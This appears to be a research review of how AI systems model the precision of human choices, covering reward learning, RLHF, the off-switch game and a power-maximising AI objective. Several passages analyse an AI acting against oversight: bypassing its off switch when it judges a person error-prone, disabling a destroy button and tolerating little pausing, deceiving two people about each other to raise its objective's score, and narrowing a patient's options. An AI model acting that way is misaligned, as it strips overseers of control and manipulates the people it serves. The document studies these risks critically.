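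Another reason to keep some theory in the model is that an assistant inferring what people want cannot separate wants from mistakes using choices alone. Zhu and colleagues' model separates the value of an option from the noise in choosing it, but only because it assumes that people want points for themselves.

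## What happens when an AI learns preferences with the wrong precision

When an AI system learns what people want, it will usually assume the wrong precision, because people's precision varies with the task, the country and the stakes. A large error can be harmless if it is the same for every choice, but even a smaller error that affects some choices more than others can reverse the system's conclusions.

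### The same error in every choice

Suppose a person follows the logit rule with a precision of $\beta$, and the system assumes a precision of $\hat\beta$. The system sees how often the person picks A over B and infers the difference in reward, $\hat r_A-\hat r_B$, that would explain this share. The share depends only on precision multiplied by the difference, so

$$\hat\beta\,(\hat r_A-\hat r_B)=\beta\,(r_A-r_B),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \hat r_A-\hat r_B=\frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}\,(r_A-r_B)$$

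If the true precision is 2 and the system assumes 1, every reward difference it learns is twice the true one. The system still ranks the options correctly. It also ranks gambles correctly, because doubling all the rewards doubles every expected reward.

The error matters if the system weighs the learned reward against something with its own scale. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the reward when the tuned language model departs from its original behaviour. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often, the true reward for one is 1 higher than for the other, and the penalty has a weight of 1. With the correct reward, the tuned model will give the better answer 73% of the time. If the assumed precision is half the true one, the learned difference in reward is 2, and the figure rises to 88%. Developers who adjust the penalty until the model behaves well will cancel this error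 without knowing it.

### Different errors in different choices

Suppose people care equally about an answer's style and accuracy, but find style much easier to judge. They compare one pair of answers that differs only in style and another that differs only in accuracy.

| Pair differs in | True difference | True precision | People pick the better answer | Difference learned with an assumed precision of 1 |
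|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 |

The system learns to weight style four times as heavily as accuracy. It still identifies the better answer in both pairs, so testing it on similar pairs would not reveal the error. The error appears when one answer is better in style and the other is better in accuracy. An answer that is 1 better in style and 2 worse in accuracy is 1 worse overall, but its learned reward is 2 − 1 = 1 higher. Changing the assumed precision cannot fix this, because it multiplies both learned differences by the same factor.

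The AI therefore gives too little weight to whatever is hard for people to judge. Such differences in precision are probably common, since people's choices in the large experiment on two-option games were noisier when the options were hard to compare.

Differences in precision between people cause a milder problem if everyone judges the same pairs. Suppose Anna, with a precision of 0.5, and Ben, with a precision of 3, each supply half the judgements. A system that assumes a precision of 1 will learn a true difference of 1 as 1.3 and a true difference of 5 as 3.2. The order is right, but the larger difference is only two and a half times the smaller one instead of five times. If Ben judges all the style questions and Anna all the accuracy questions, the distortion is like the one in the table.

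### Which errors the logit rule tolerates

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's rewards from a sequence of actions, such as a drive through a city. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that the rescaling argument extends to this setting. With unlimited data, a system that assumes the logit rule with the wrong precision still learns a reward that correctly ranks every possible way of behaving. This guarantee holds for no other error in the model of the person. It requires the true precision to be the same in every situation the person faces, though that precision may depend on what the person wants.

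The logit rule works under much weaker assumptions if the system only needs to find the best way of behaving. It is enough that the person is always most likely to take the best action and sometimes takes each of the others, so precision can vary from situation to situation. This condition fails for systematic errors like those of the students in Nairobi, who gave the tempting wrong answer more often than the correct one. The guarantee of finding the best behavior also does not help with the trade-off between style and accuracy, because it covers only the situations and actions in which the system has observed the person.

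Other parts of the model must be specified much more carefully than precision. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that even a tiny error in the assumed discount rate, which describes how much less people value later rewards, removes any useful guarantee about the inferred preferences. Suppose a person values money next year at 90% of money today, but the system assumes 91%. The person is indifferent to a deal that costs $90,000 now and pays $100,000 next year. The system calculates that the deal is worth a net $1,000 to them today, so it infers that they dislike something about it. This imaginary dislike grows with the sums involved.

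Small errors in the observed behaviour can also be serious. Someone who picks A over B 50.1% of the time prefers A, and someone who picks A 49.9% of the time prefers B, but telling them apart takes an enormous amount of data. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the scale of the rewards, so confusing these two people counts as a complete failure under it. Neither person would lose much from the mistake, so the result sounds somewhat worse than it is. Skalse and Abate also note that ruling out some reward functions in advance could remove part of the problem.

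Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learned reward can fail in a new environment even if the model of the person is perfect. Suppose a commuter takes a bus that is late half the time. The commuter's choices reveal the average value of taking the bus, but not how much better a punctual trip is than a late one. If the bus becomes more reliable, an AI that learned from these choices cannot work out how much more the commuter will value it.

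### How large the reward error can become

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how errors in the model of a person affect the inferred reward. It first shows that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the error in the reward nearly as large as possible.

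The proof relies on a contrived case in which a person with one particular goal is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to press the pedal by almost exactly the amount in the data. This deviation covers such a narrow range of amounts that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions. But a system that sees only this action, and doesn't know about the deviation, will infer the wrong goal. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the deviation has to coincide with the observed actions.

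Their second result gives a limit on the error if behaviour responds smoothly enough to rewards:

$$\text{expected squared error in the reward}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times\text{error in the model of the person}$$

The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The constant c is small if choices hardly respond to a change in rewards, such as when one option is so much better that people almost always choose it.

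The limit can be very loose. Suppose the true difference between two options is 1 and the person's precision is 0.5, but the system assumes it is 1. The error in the model is then 0.028. If the system allows for any difference between −5 and 5, c is only 0.0066, and the formula guarantees only that the learned difference is within 2.9 of the truth. The system actually learns a difference of 0.5, which is off by 0.5.

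In the experiments, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the role of chance. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the model of their behavior. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the model of the players did, with no sudden failures.

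Skalse and Abate object that the smoothness condition is hard to interpret and that the distance between two rewards is a poor measure of error. By that measure, doubling every reward is a large error even though it changes no ranking, while reversing the sign of very small rewards is a small one. They therefore don't count a wrong β as an error, whereas for Hong and colleagues it can be a large one. The first view suits a system that only ranks options, and the second suits one that weighs the reward against a fixed cost.

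### Why overestimating precision does more harm

A system with little data has a further problem, because the assumed precision determines how much it concludes from each choice. Suppose the system starts with equal odds that a person prefers A by 1 or B by 1, and the person then picks A. With an assumed precision of 3, the system will be 95% confident that the person prefers A. If the person's true precision is only 0.5, it will be wrong 38% of the time. If the system instead assumes 0.5 and the true precision is 3, it will be 62% confident and right 95% of the time. Its best guess is the same in both cases, but the system that assumes 0.5 needs more evidence to reach the same confidence.

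Assuming a high precision also makes it harder for an AI to recover from a person's mistakes. Suppose someone picks an option worth 2 less than the alternative. If the AI assumes a precision of 1, this choice has a probability of 12% under the true rewards. If it assumes 5, the probability is less than 0.01%, so a single mistake can lead the AI to almost rule out the true rewards.

Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations. A robot had to learn which colours of square a simulated person wanted it to visit, from five demonstrations, comparisons or stop commands. When the feedback was very noisy, a robot that assumed a β of 1 did much worse than one that had first estimated β from feedback about four known goals. When the person was more precise than the robot assumed, the wrong β did little harm. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing a low β when no good estimate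 is available.

This advice works less well for a system that chooses what to ask. Demonstrations are the most informative feedback from a very precise person, but comparisons are the most informative from an imprecise one, because they offer only two options, which the system can choose to be informative. In one simulation, the person was far more precise in comparisons than in demonstrations. A robot that assumed a β of 1 for every kind of feedback chose its questions badly, partly because it underestimated the comparisons.

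Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, which no value of β describes exactly. Estimating β improved the learned rewards for people who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moments of an experience, but not for people who were too optimistic or too pessimistic. The estimate of β was nearly the same across goals for short-sighted people, but it varied for optimists and pessimists, so an estimate from one goal could be wrong for another.

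A test with seven people gave similar results. They gave demonstrations through controls that sometimes slipped, and estimating β for these demonstrations led to better rewards. Estimating β made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot chose between the two kinds of feedback. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

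An earlier set of simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021), suggests that using the wrong model of a person's bias can impair reward learning more than the bias itself. When the system was given the type of bias, it learned rewards about equally well from most simulated people. When it always used the logit rule with a β of 10, it did much worse. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away, and the system infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

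### A separate precision for each comparison

Giving each kind of feedback its own β does not help if people are reliable on some questions and biased on others. Horter and colleagues therefore let a language model, the judge, set β for each comparison. The judge reads the question, both answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the choice. The precision is then

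$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

β is one half when D equals θ, and k determines how quickly β changes around that point. With a θ of 0.5 and a k of 10, for example, β is 0.95 if D is 0.2 and 0.05 if D is 0.8. The judge assesses the chosen answer, so a person who avoids the bias in a tricky question still gets a high β.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two collections of questions that tend to elicit biases, one with 205 questions and one with about 29,000. They simulated feedback by pairing a correct answer to each question with a biased one, and usually labelled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They used these labels to tune Mistral-7B, a small language model. Before tuning, it answered 42% of the questions in the larger collection correctly.

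| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 worked no better than fixing it at 1. This is expected from the rescaling argument, since a constant β changes the size of the learned rewards but not which answer gets the higher one. When a system learns from a single question with three biased labels and one correct label, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if its label's β is more than three times that of the biased labels.

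The method's success depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. In the larger collection, the judge identified the more biased answer 82% of the time, after a correction based on 20 labelled examples for each type of bias. The tuned model's accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than the fixed-β model's on the 21 types that the judge got right more than 85% of the time. The gain was at most one point on the four types where the judge did little better than chance. On the smaller collection, the tuned model also did much better than the fixed-β model, but its advantage over the untuned model was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

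These results show that a capable judge can protect a model from bad labels, but they provide little evidence about people's precision. β in this method mostly reflects whether the judge rates an answer as wrong, and Horter and colleagues also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ. Many preferences have no correct answer, so a judge could mistake an unusual taste for a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but argue that decades of psychological experiments justify correcting well-known biases.

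### A separate precision for each rater

Another approach is to estimate β separately for each rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistical problems in RLHF, describes this as common but notes that each rater's β stays fixed across all contexts. Separate estimates would correct the distortion that arises when Ben judges style and Anna judges accuracy, but they would not help if every rater judges style more precisely than accuracy. Some newer models therefore let precision depend on the context or on characteristics of the rater.

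Estimating a number for each rater also requires enough data on each rater. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied a related problem with 1,394 people who had scored language models' answers from 0 to 100. Some people use the whole scale, and others give nearly everything a score between 60 and 80. Raj estimated how many points each person's score rose when the reward model's score rose by one unit, and moved each estimate towards the group average:

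$$\text{final estimate}=w\times\text{own estimate}+(1-w)\times\text{group average}$$

The weight w on a person's own estimate is the variance of the true values between people, divided by the sum of that variance and the estimate's error variance. Suppose the group average is 6 points, one rater's own estimate is 10, the variance between people is 4 and the error variance is 12. The weight is then 4/16, and the final estimate is 7. With ten times as many scores from this rater, the error variance would fall to 1.2 and the final estimate would rise to 9.1.

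This method reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores from 25.5 points to 23.3. Using each person's own estimate without moving it towards the average reduced the error to 23.7. But the share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly stayed at 68%, because stretching or shifting one person's scale doesn't change the order of that person's scores. Scale use is also different from precision, since someone can use the whole scale and still score erratically.

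Group characteristics were a poor substitute for individual data. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency, and found only one reliable link, which explained less than 2% of the variation in raters' baseline scores. A company would therefore gain little by assigning each rater a scale based on country or education, at least with this kind of data.

A system can also model the cause of people's mistakes. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated people who choose well given what they remember but gradually forget what they have seen. Their method needed fewer than 100 steps through a maze to estimate how quickly a simulated person forgets. An assistant could then give a forgetful person a reminder instead of treating their detour as noise or as a sign of what they want. The method has not been tested on real people, and it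 assumes the person's goal is known.

### When a robot should let a person stop it

The assumed precision can also determine whether a system accepts human control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can bypass its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. The robot never does worse by deferring if the person always decides correctly, but it may do better by acting alone if the person makes mistakes. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

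Suppose an action is worth +2 to the person with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise. Acting alone has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. The person knows which value is correct and follows the logit rule, so they approve a good action, or stop a bad one, with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta}}$$

The expected value of deferring is 1.2p − 0.8(1 − p), or 2p − 0.8. This exceeds 0.4 if p is above 0.6, which requires a β above ln(1.5)/2, or about 0.20.

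| β | Person decides correctly | Value of deferring | Better choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.30 | Act alone |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.49 | Defer |
| 1 | 88% | 0.96 | Defer |
| 3 | 99.8% | 1.20 | Defer |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer if the person is more likely than the robot to be right about the action. A robot that is 90% confident in the action should defer only if β is above 1.1, and one that is 99% confident only if β is above 2.3. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less reason to defer if it is very certain of what an irrational person wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a boundedly rational person will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty is not enough, because the robot in the table is far from certain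 and still acts alone at a β of 0.1.

An estimate near the threshold can easily put the robot on the wrong side of it. If the true β is 0.25 and the robot's estimate is 0.15, the robot will act alone. The expected loss is only about 0.05, but the person can no longer stop the robot. More data would improve the estimate slowly. After 100 observed decisions, the share of correct ones would typically still be off by about 5 percentage points, which is as large as the difference between the shares implied by these two values of β.

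A low estimate of β makes a system that learns preferences less sure of its conclusions, but it makes the robot in the off-switch game more likely to override the person. A designer who uses the same estimate in both systems therefore can't make both safer just by raising or lowering it.

If the robot is unsure of β, it should average the person's chance of deciding correctly, not β itself. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0 or 3, and the person decides correctly 50% of the time if it is 0 and 99.8% if it is 3. The average chance is about 75%, but using the average β of 1.5 would give 95%. A robot that is 90% confident in its action should therefore act alone, but it would defer if it averaged β.

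A change in stakes can have the same effect as a bad estimate. Suppose a person decides correctly 88% of the time when an action is worth +20 or −20, which gives a β of 0.1. If the robot uses this β for an action worth +2 or −2, it will predict that the person is right only 55% of the time, so it will act alone. But in the experiment with prizes of $2.50 and $22, people's accuracy depended much less on the stakes than a constant β implies. If a tenfold reduction in stakes only halves the product of β and the stakes, the person will still be right 73% of the time, and the robot should defer.

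## An AI objective that contains human precision in its formula

Reward learning uses precision to infer what people want. An AI could instead try to keep many different goals within people's reach, without inferring which ones they have. Heitzig and Potham proposed such an objective in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), and their 2026 paper derives a revised version from axioms. They argue that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour.

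An AI with this objective does not have to separate what people want from their mistakes. It still needs a model of how people would act if they had a given goal, and that model can contain β. Outside an experiment, estimating β requires knowing what people were trying to do, which partly brings back the problem of separating what they want from their mistakes.

### Power in bits

A goal in this theory is a set of states of the world that a person might want, such as being home by six. For each possible goal g, the AI calculates $C_g$, the probability that the person would reach g if they wanted it, with a reduction for delay. The person's power is

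$$\text{power}=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

Someone who can choose between k certain outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, so two outcomes give 1 bit and eight give 3.

The exponent ζ expresses a preference for reliability. Suppose a person can try for any of four outcomes but succeeds only half the time. This ability is worth 1 bit when ζ is 1, the same as a choice between two certain outcomes, but 0 bits when ζ is 2. Heitzig and Potham recommend 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetric. Full control over k outcomes then gives $+\log_2 k$ bits, and k equally likely outcomes that the person cannot influence give $-\log_2 k$.

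β enters through $C_g$. Suppose two buttons lead to two different goals, and ignore delay. At a β of 3, the person presses the right button 95% of the time and has 0.86 bits of power. At a β of 1, they press it 73% of the time and have 0.10 bits. At 0, they press at random and have −1 bit.

β multiplies a difference in the chance of reaching a goal, which is at most 1. A laboratory estimate per cent or per dollar therefore cannot go straight into the formula, since there is no exchange rate between dollars and goals.

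For a group, the AI tries to keep the sum of $2^{-\xi\,\times\,\text{power}}$ over all people small, now and in the future. With a ξ of 1, if two people each have 1 bit of power, no increase in one person's power can make up for reducing the other's to 0. In simulations for *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found that serving only one user reduced a bystander's control over events in 27% to 96% of the simple grid worlds they generated, with large differences between assistants.

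### How many options to offer

Suppose the AI can offer a person any number k of options, each certain to achieve a different goal. Under the logit rule, the person picks the option they want with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

and their power is $\log_2 k+\zeta\log_2 p$. A longer menu makes more goals possible but also makes mistakes more likely. Power is highest where the two effects balance:

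$$\frac{1}{k}=\frac{\zeta}{e^{\beta}+k-1},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad k=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

Heitzig and Potham suggest a β of about 3 to 7. They base this range on an assumption that people err between 0.1% and 5% of the time, not on measurements. With a ζ of 2, the best menu has 19 options at a β of 3 and 1,096 at a β of 7. The table shows what happens if the AI assumes the wrong end of the range. The fourth column applies to people whose goal is on the menu.

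| True β | Assumed β | Options offered | Person picks the intended option | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 19 | 53% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7 | 1,096 | 2% | −1.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1,096 | 50% | 8.1 |
| 7 | 3 | 19 | 98% | 4.2 |

Either error causes a loss of 3.9 bits. Smaller errors cause much smaller losses, about a third of a bit when the estimate is off by 1 and about 1.3 bits when it is off by 2.

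The two losses are equal for an individual, but they contribute unequally to the sum over a group. With ξ = 1, a menu that is too long adds 2.6 to the sum and one that is too short adds 0.05, because the formula gives most weight to people with little power. An AI that serves a mixed group should therefore favour a low β when it designs menus. Ghosal and colleagues give the same advice for reward learning.

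Even with the right β, the menu that maximises a person's power is surprisingly long. With a ζ of 2, a person with a β of 7 picks the wrong option from that menu half the time, although they make a mistake only about once in 1,100 choices between two options. The share of correct choices from the menu is roughly (ζ − 1)/ζ. With a ζ of 10, the same person would get 122 options and pick the right one 90% of the time. Few people would want an assistant that leads them to the wrong choice half the time, so a ζ of 2, despite its elegant symmetry, may be too low for menus.

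The formula also assumes that β stays constant as the menu grows. *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates* (Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues, 2005) tested this kind of assumption with choices between journeys that differed in time and cost. The researchers varied the number of options and four other features of the task, and all five affected how consistently people chose. If β is 7 for two options and falls by only 0.5 each time the menu doubles, the best menu has about 46 options instead of 1,096.

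Experiments offer a rough check on the suggested range. In the 11-country learning task, people picked the better symbol about 80% of the time, and picking it raised their chance of a payout by 50 percentage points. If the goal is a payout, this implies a β of 2.8 and a menu of 15 options. But people were still learning what the symbols paid, so their β with full information could be higher.

### Asking for confirmation

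The number of times the AI should ask for confirmation depends much less on precision. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person wants the AI to do either A or B, gives an order, and is then asked to confirm it k − 1 times. Each of these k answers, counting the order, is wrong with probability ε. The AI acts only if all k answers agree, and otherwise the person starts again. Each answer takes one time step, and each step of delay multiplies the result's value to the person by γ.

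All k answers are right with probability $(1-\epsilon)^k$ and all are wrong with probability $\epsilon^k$. The remaining probability, $q_k=1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k$, is the chance of starting again. The person's discounted chance of getting what they want is

$$C=\frac{\gamma^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k q_k}$$

The table gives this value for a patience γ of 0.99.

| Error rate | No confirmation | One confirmation | Two confirmations |
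|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **0.9801** | 0.9796 | 0.9694 |
| 10% | 0.8910 | **0.9639** | 0.9584 |
| 30% | 0.6930 | 0.8163 | **0.8562** |

The best number of confirmations increases only from zero to two as the error rate rises from 1% to 30%. It falls again as the error rate approaches 50%, because people then often fail to confirm a correct order.

For small error rates and a patience of 0.99, the best number of answers is roughly 4.6/β, so it changes slowly, while the best menu size grows exponentially with β. As β rises from 3 to 7, the AI goes from asking for one confirmation to asking for none. Assuming the wrong end of this range loses at most 0.1 bits when choosing the number of answers, compared with 3.9 bits when choosing the menu size. An AI with an unreliable estimate of β could therefore ask for confirmation about the right number of times but might offer far too many or too few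 options.

Patience matters at least as much as precision. At an error rate of 10%, the AI should not ask a person with a patience of 0.9 for confirmation. The 2025 version of the formula does not discount the first attempt, and at the same error rate with a patience of 0.99, it gives two confirmations instead of one. Both versions assume that the AI considers only the person's present power. An AI that also considered later power would have a reason to ask more often, because acting on an irreversible order ends the person's ability to change their mind.

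### Commitments

An AI can also increase people's power by committing itself in advance. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI that can do task A or task B for a person who wants one of them. If the AI labels two buttons and commits to obeying them, the person knows which one to press. If it leaves them unlabelled, the person presses at random and has −1 bit of power. If the AI simply does one of the tasks, one goal is certain and the person has 0 bits.

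The labelled buttons give the person more than 0 bits only if they press the right one more than 71% of the time, which requires a β above 0.88 when ζ is 2. If β is lower, the AI picks a task itself and offers no choice. As in the off-switch game, an AI that underestimates β can take a decision away from someone who would usually have got it right. An AI that favours low estimates of β to avoid overlong menus moves closer to the 0.88 threshold.

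The proof that commitments are optimal in general covers only a single, perfectly rational human. The 2025 version also assumes that people expect the AI to take the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentives it creates, not for its realism. A designer who replaced it with a more accurate model of people's expectations would have to check that the AI still had a reason to make commitments.

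### Pause and destroy buttons

The 2026 paper considers an AI that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The person has more power while the AI is running, because it helps them, and a little more power if they can press a button. For most parameter values, the AI disables the destroy button, which would end its help permanently, and leaves the pause button enabled.

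The pause button is less secure than this suggests. In one of Heitzig and Potham's calculations, the person's power is 100 with the AI's help and 90 without it, and the AI gives each later step 99% of the weight of the one before. If there is a real chance that the person will use the destroy button, the AI enables only the pause button as long as the chance of a pause is below about 1 in 11 at each step. The AI accepts less pausing when it believes it helps more. If the person's power without help is 50, the limit in the same equations is about 1 in 100.

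This model takes the probabilities of button presses as inputs rather than deriving them from β. But an AI that expects people to make many mistakes would probably also expect more accidental presses. The model gives the AI no way to tell an accidental press from a well-founded one, so a person who often had good reasons to pause the AI would lose the button just as a careless person would.

### States where people choose more precisely

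Both papers allow β to depend on the situation, which is more realistic than a constant because people's precision varies between tasks. But Heitzig and Potham point out that a variable β gives the AI an incentive to choose situations in which β is high. With a ζ of 2 and the best menu, power is about 1.44β − 2 bits, so raising β by 1 adds as much power as multiplying the number of certain options by 2.7.

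The AI could raise β in welcome ways, such as explaining the options more clearly or giving people more time to decide, but it could also raise β by keeping people away from difficult choices. Suppose it estimates that a patient has a β of 2 when choosing among eight treatments that are hard to compare, and a β of 5 when choosing among four simple ones. By these estimates, the eight treatments give 1.1 bits of power and the four give 1.9, so the AI offers only the four. If the patient's true β for the hard choice is 4, the eight treatments would have given 2.7 bits, and the AI has removed options that the patient could have handled.

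A low estimate of β doesn't necessarily mean that people are making mistakes, which makes the danger greater. For example, the extra noise that Zhu and colleagues found in unequal games may have reflected concern for fairness. An AI that used such estimates might steer people away from decisions in which fairness matters because it would infer that they choose badly there.

The AI may also increase people's power by misleading them about each other. In an example from the 2025 paper, each of two people reaches their goal 75% of the time if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, that person succeeds a third of the time and the other always succeeds. If neither cooperates, each succeeds a sixth of the time. A rational person cooperates only if they expect the other not to. The AI can convince each of them that the other will not cooperate, so both cooperate. This deception scores higher under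 the objective because it makes the worse-off person much more powerful. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for causing false beliefs about other people.

### One precision, several predictions

Even an exact value of β may not determine what a person will do. In another example from the 2025 paper, a person earns 1 point each time they choose to stay, and can then choose again. If they leave, they earn nothing from then on. Leaving is always a mistake, but how bad a mistake depends on how likely the person is to leave by accident later.

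If p is the probability of staying, the logit rule requires

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta/(1-\gamma p)}}$$

With a β of 0.2 and a γ of 0.99, this equation has three solutions, at about 63%, 93% and almost 100%. The paper prints different probabilities, but these satisfy its stated equations. A person who expects to slip soon sees little value in staying, so they take less care and do slip soon, while someone who expects to choose well later has much more to lose and almost never leaves.

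An AI that knew β exactly would still have to work out which of these predictions was right. This problem disappears if no situation can recur, because the AI can then calculate behaviour backwards from the end. The 2026 paper assumes that situations cannot recur, but most of daily life consists of situations that do.

### Proofs, a simulation and conjectures

The menu and confirmation results follow mathematically from simple one-person models. The power formula follows from axioms, except for how $C_g$ accounts for delay, where Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest form that met their conditions. The two-button result combines equations with numerical calculations for particular values. None of these results tests whether people behave as the models assume.

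The only experimental evidence is a 2025 simulation by Heitzig and Potham. In a small grid world, a simulated person stood behind a locked door they could not open, and the AI did not know which square the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the AI fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The AI did not need a precise estimate of β for this task, because opening the door gives even a fairly careless person access to more squares. Heitzig and Potham did not test how the AI's behaviour changed with β.

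Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to follow social norms and to withhold means of self-harm from people who might use them. In the 2026 paper, they present these as hypotheses without formal analysis and call for tests with real people in large environments. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* takes a related idea further in practice. It uses only human-written text to fine-tune language models to increase people's ability to bring about changes they want.

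### Priors over β and convenient errors

Heitzig and Potham propose handling an uncertain β with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value. The AI then averages its predictions over these values. If the AI considers every β between 3 and 7 equally likely, averaging the chance of a correct choice leads to a menu of about 315 options. With this menu, a person whose β is 3 gets 0.2 bits, and a person whose β is 7 gets 7.6. This is better than assuming a β of 7 for everyone, but the less precise person still loses 2.2 of a possible 2.4 bits.

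The result depends on what the AI averages. If it calculates power separately for each β and averages the results, the best menu has about 148 options, and people at either end of the range lose about 1.3 bits. Averaging power this way protects less precise people better but departs from the paper's method.

A prior helps only if it covers the true value. The range of 3 to 7 excludes people with a β of 2.2, who choose the wrong one of two options 10% of the time. Heitzig and Potham also suggest estimating β from observations in each situation, and cite research that classifies mental workload from brain recordings. Before workload could be used to estimate β, someone would have to establish how it relates to precision.

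Another safeguard is to have the AI choose at random, with higher probabilities for states that give people more power, instead of always choosing the best state. This leaves room for small errors in the model, but not large ones. If the AI assumes a β of 7, it calculates that the menu of 1,096 options is 3.9 bits better than the menu of 19. With the setting from the grid-world simulation, it would be over 700,000 times as likely to pick the longer menu.

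Heitzig and Potham are most concerned about how the AI acquires its model of people. They warn that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model, especially of human behaviour, and call for independent attempts to make the whole approach fail. Such an error could be large. In the menu example, if the assumed β drifts from 3 to 7 while people stay the same, the power the AI calculates rises from 2.4 to 8.1 bits, while the person's actual power falls to −1.5 bits. A developer could reduce this risk by fitting β to people's choices in a separate process that doesn't reward higher values.

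## AI systems that have used fitted parameters with real people

In April 2011, the US Coast Guard began planning its patrols in the port of Boston with PROTECT, a system that uses a quantal response model of attackers. In *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013) believe this was the first use of such a model outside research. According to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, New York followed in early 2012, and its success led the Coast Guard to extend the system to Los Angeles and Long Beach.

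### Patrols in the port of Boston

The Coast Guard has too few boats to guard every bridge and ferry terminal all the time, and attackers can watch the patrols before they choose a target. PROTECT therefore randomises the patrols. It assumes an attacker knows how often boats cover each target and chooses between targets by the logit rule. It then looks for the patrol frequencies with the best expected result for the Coast Guard.

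Nobody had data from which to estimate λ, so An and colleagues ruled out random and perfectly rational attackers and asked experts on terrorist behaviour, who suggested a broad range. With the Boston payoffs, which ran from −5 to 10 for the attacker, a λ of 0.5 implied nearly random attacks, and a λ of 4 implied that almost all attackers would pick the same target. They treated every value between 0.5 and 4 as equally likely and chose 1.5 because its patrols did best on average, which makes it a sensible value for planning but not a measurement of anyone's precision.

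An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. One Coast Guard boat can guard either a terminal or a pier. An attacker gains 10 by attacking the terminal when it is unguarded, 5 by attacking the pier when it is unguarded, and 0 if the attack fails. The Coast Guard loses whatever the attacker gains.

| Precision assumed | Time at the terminal | Expected loss if the true precision is 0.5 | Expected loss if it is 4 |
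|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 3.28 | 3.52 |
| 1.5 | 68% | 3.30 | 3.34 |
| Infinite | 67% | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The patrols barely change with λ, so a rough estimate is good enough here. Underestimating λ is worse than overestimating it, whereas in reward learning underestimating is usually safer. A defender who expects careless attackers spends too much time at the terminal, so a precise attacker goes to the pier.

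An and colleagues tested the Boston patrols against simulated attackers with a λ between 0 and 6. Patrols planned for a λ of 1.5 did better than patrols planned for perfectly rational attackers when the attackers' λ was anywhere from 0.5 to 4. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) also simulated attackers who misjudged the patrols, crews who missed some of their patrols, and wrong payoffs. The advantage grew when crews missed patrols, because a plan for perfectly rational attackers makes several targets equally attractive, so any lapse creates a weak spot. But every simulated attacker followed the logit rule, so the tests covered wrong values of λ but not attackers who choose targets by a different rule.

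People played attackers in a separate online game with eight targets. The defender did better by assuming quantal response than by assuming perfect rationality in all seven sets of payoffs, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The players were earning 10 cents a point, so their choices are weak evidence of how terrorists would behave.

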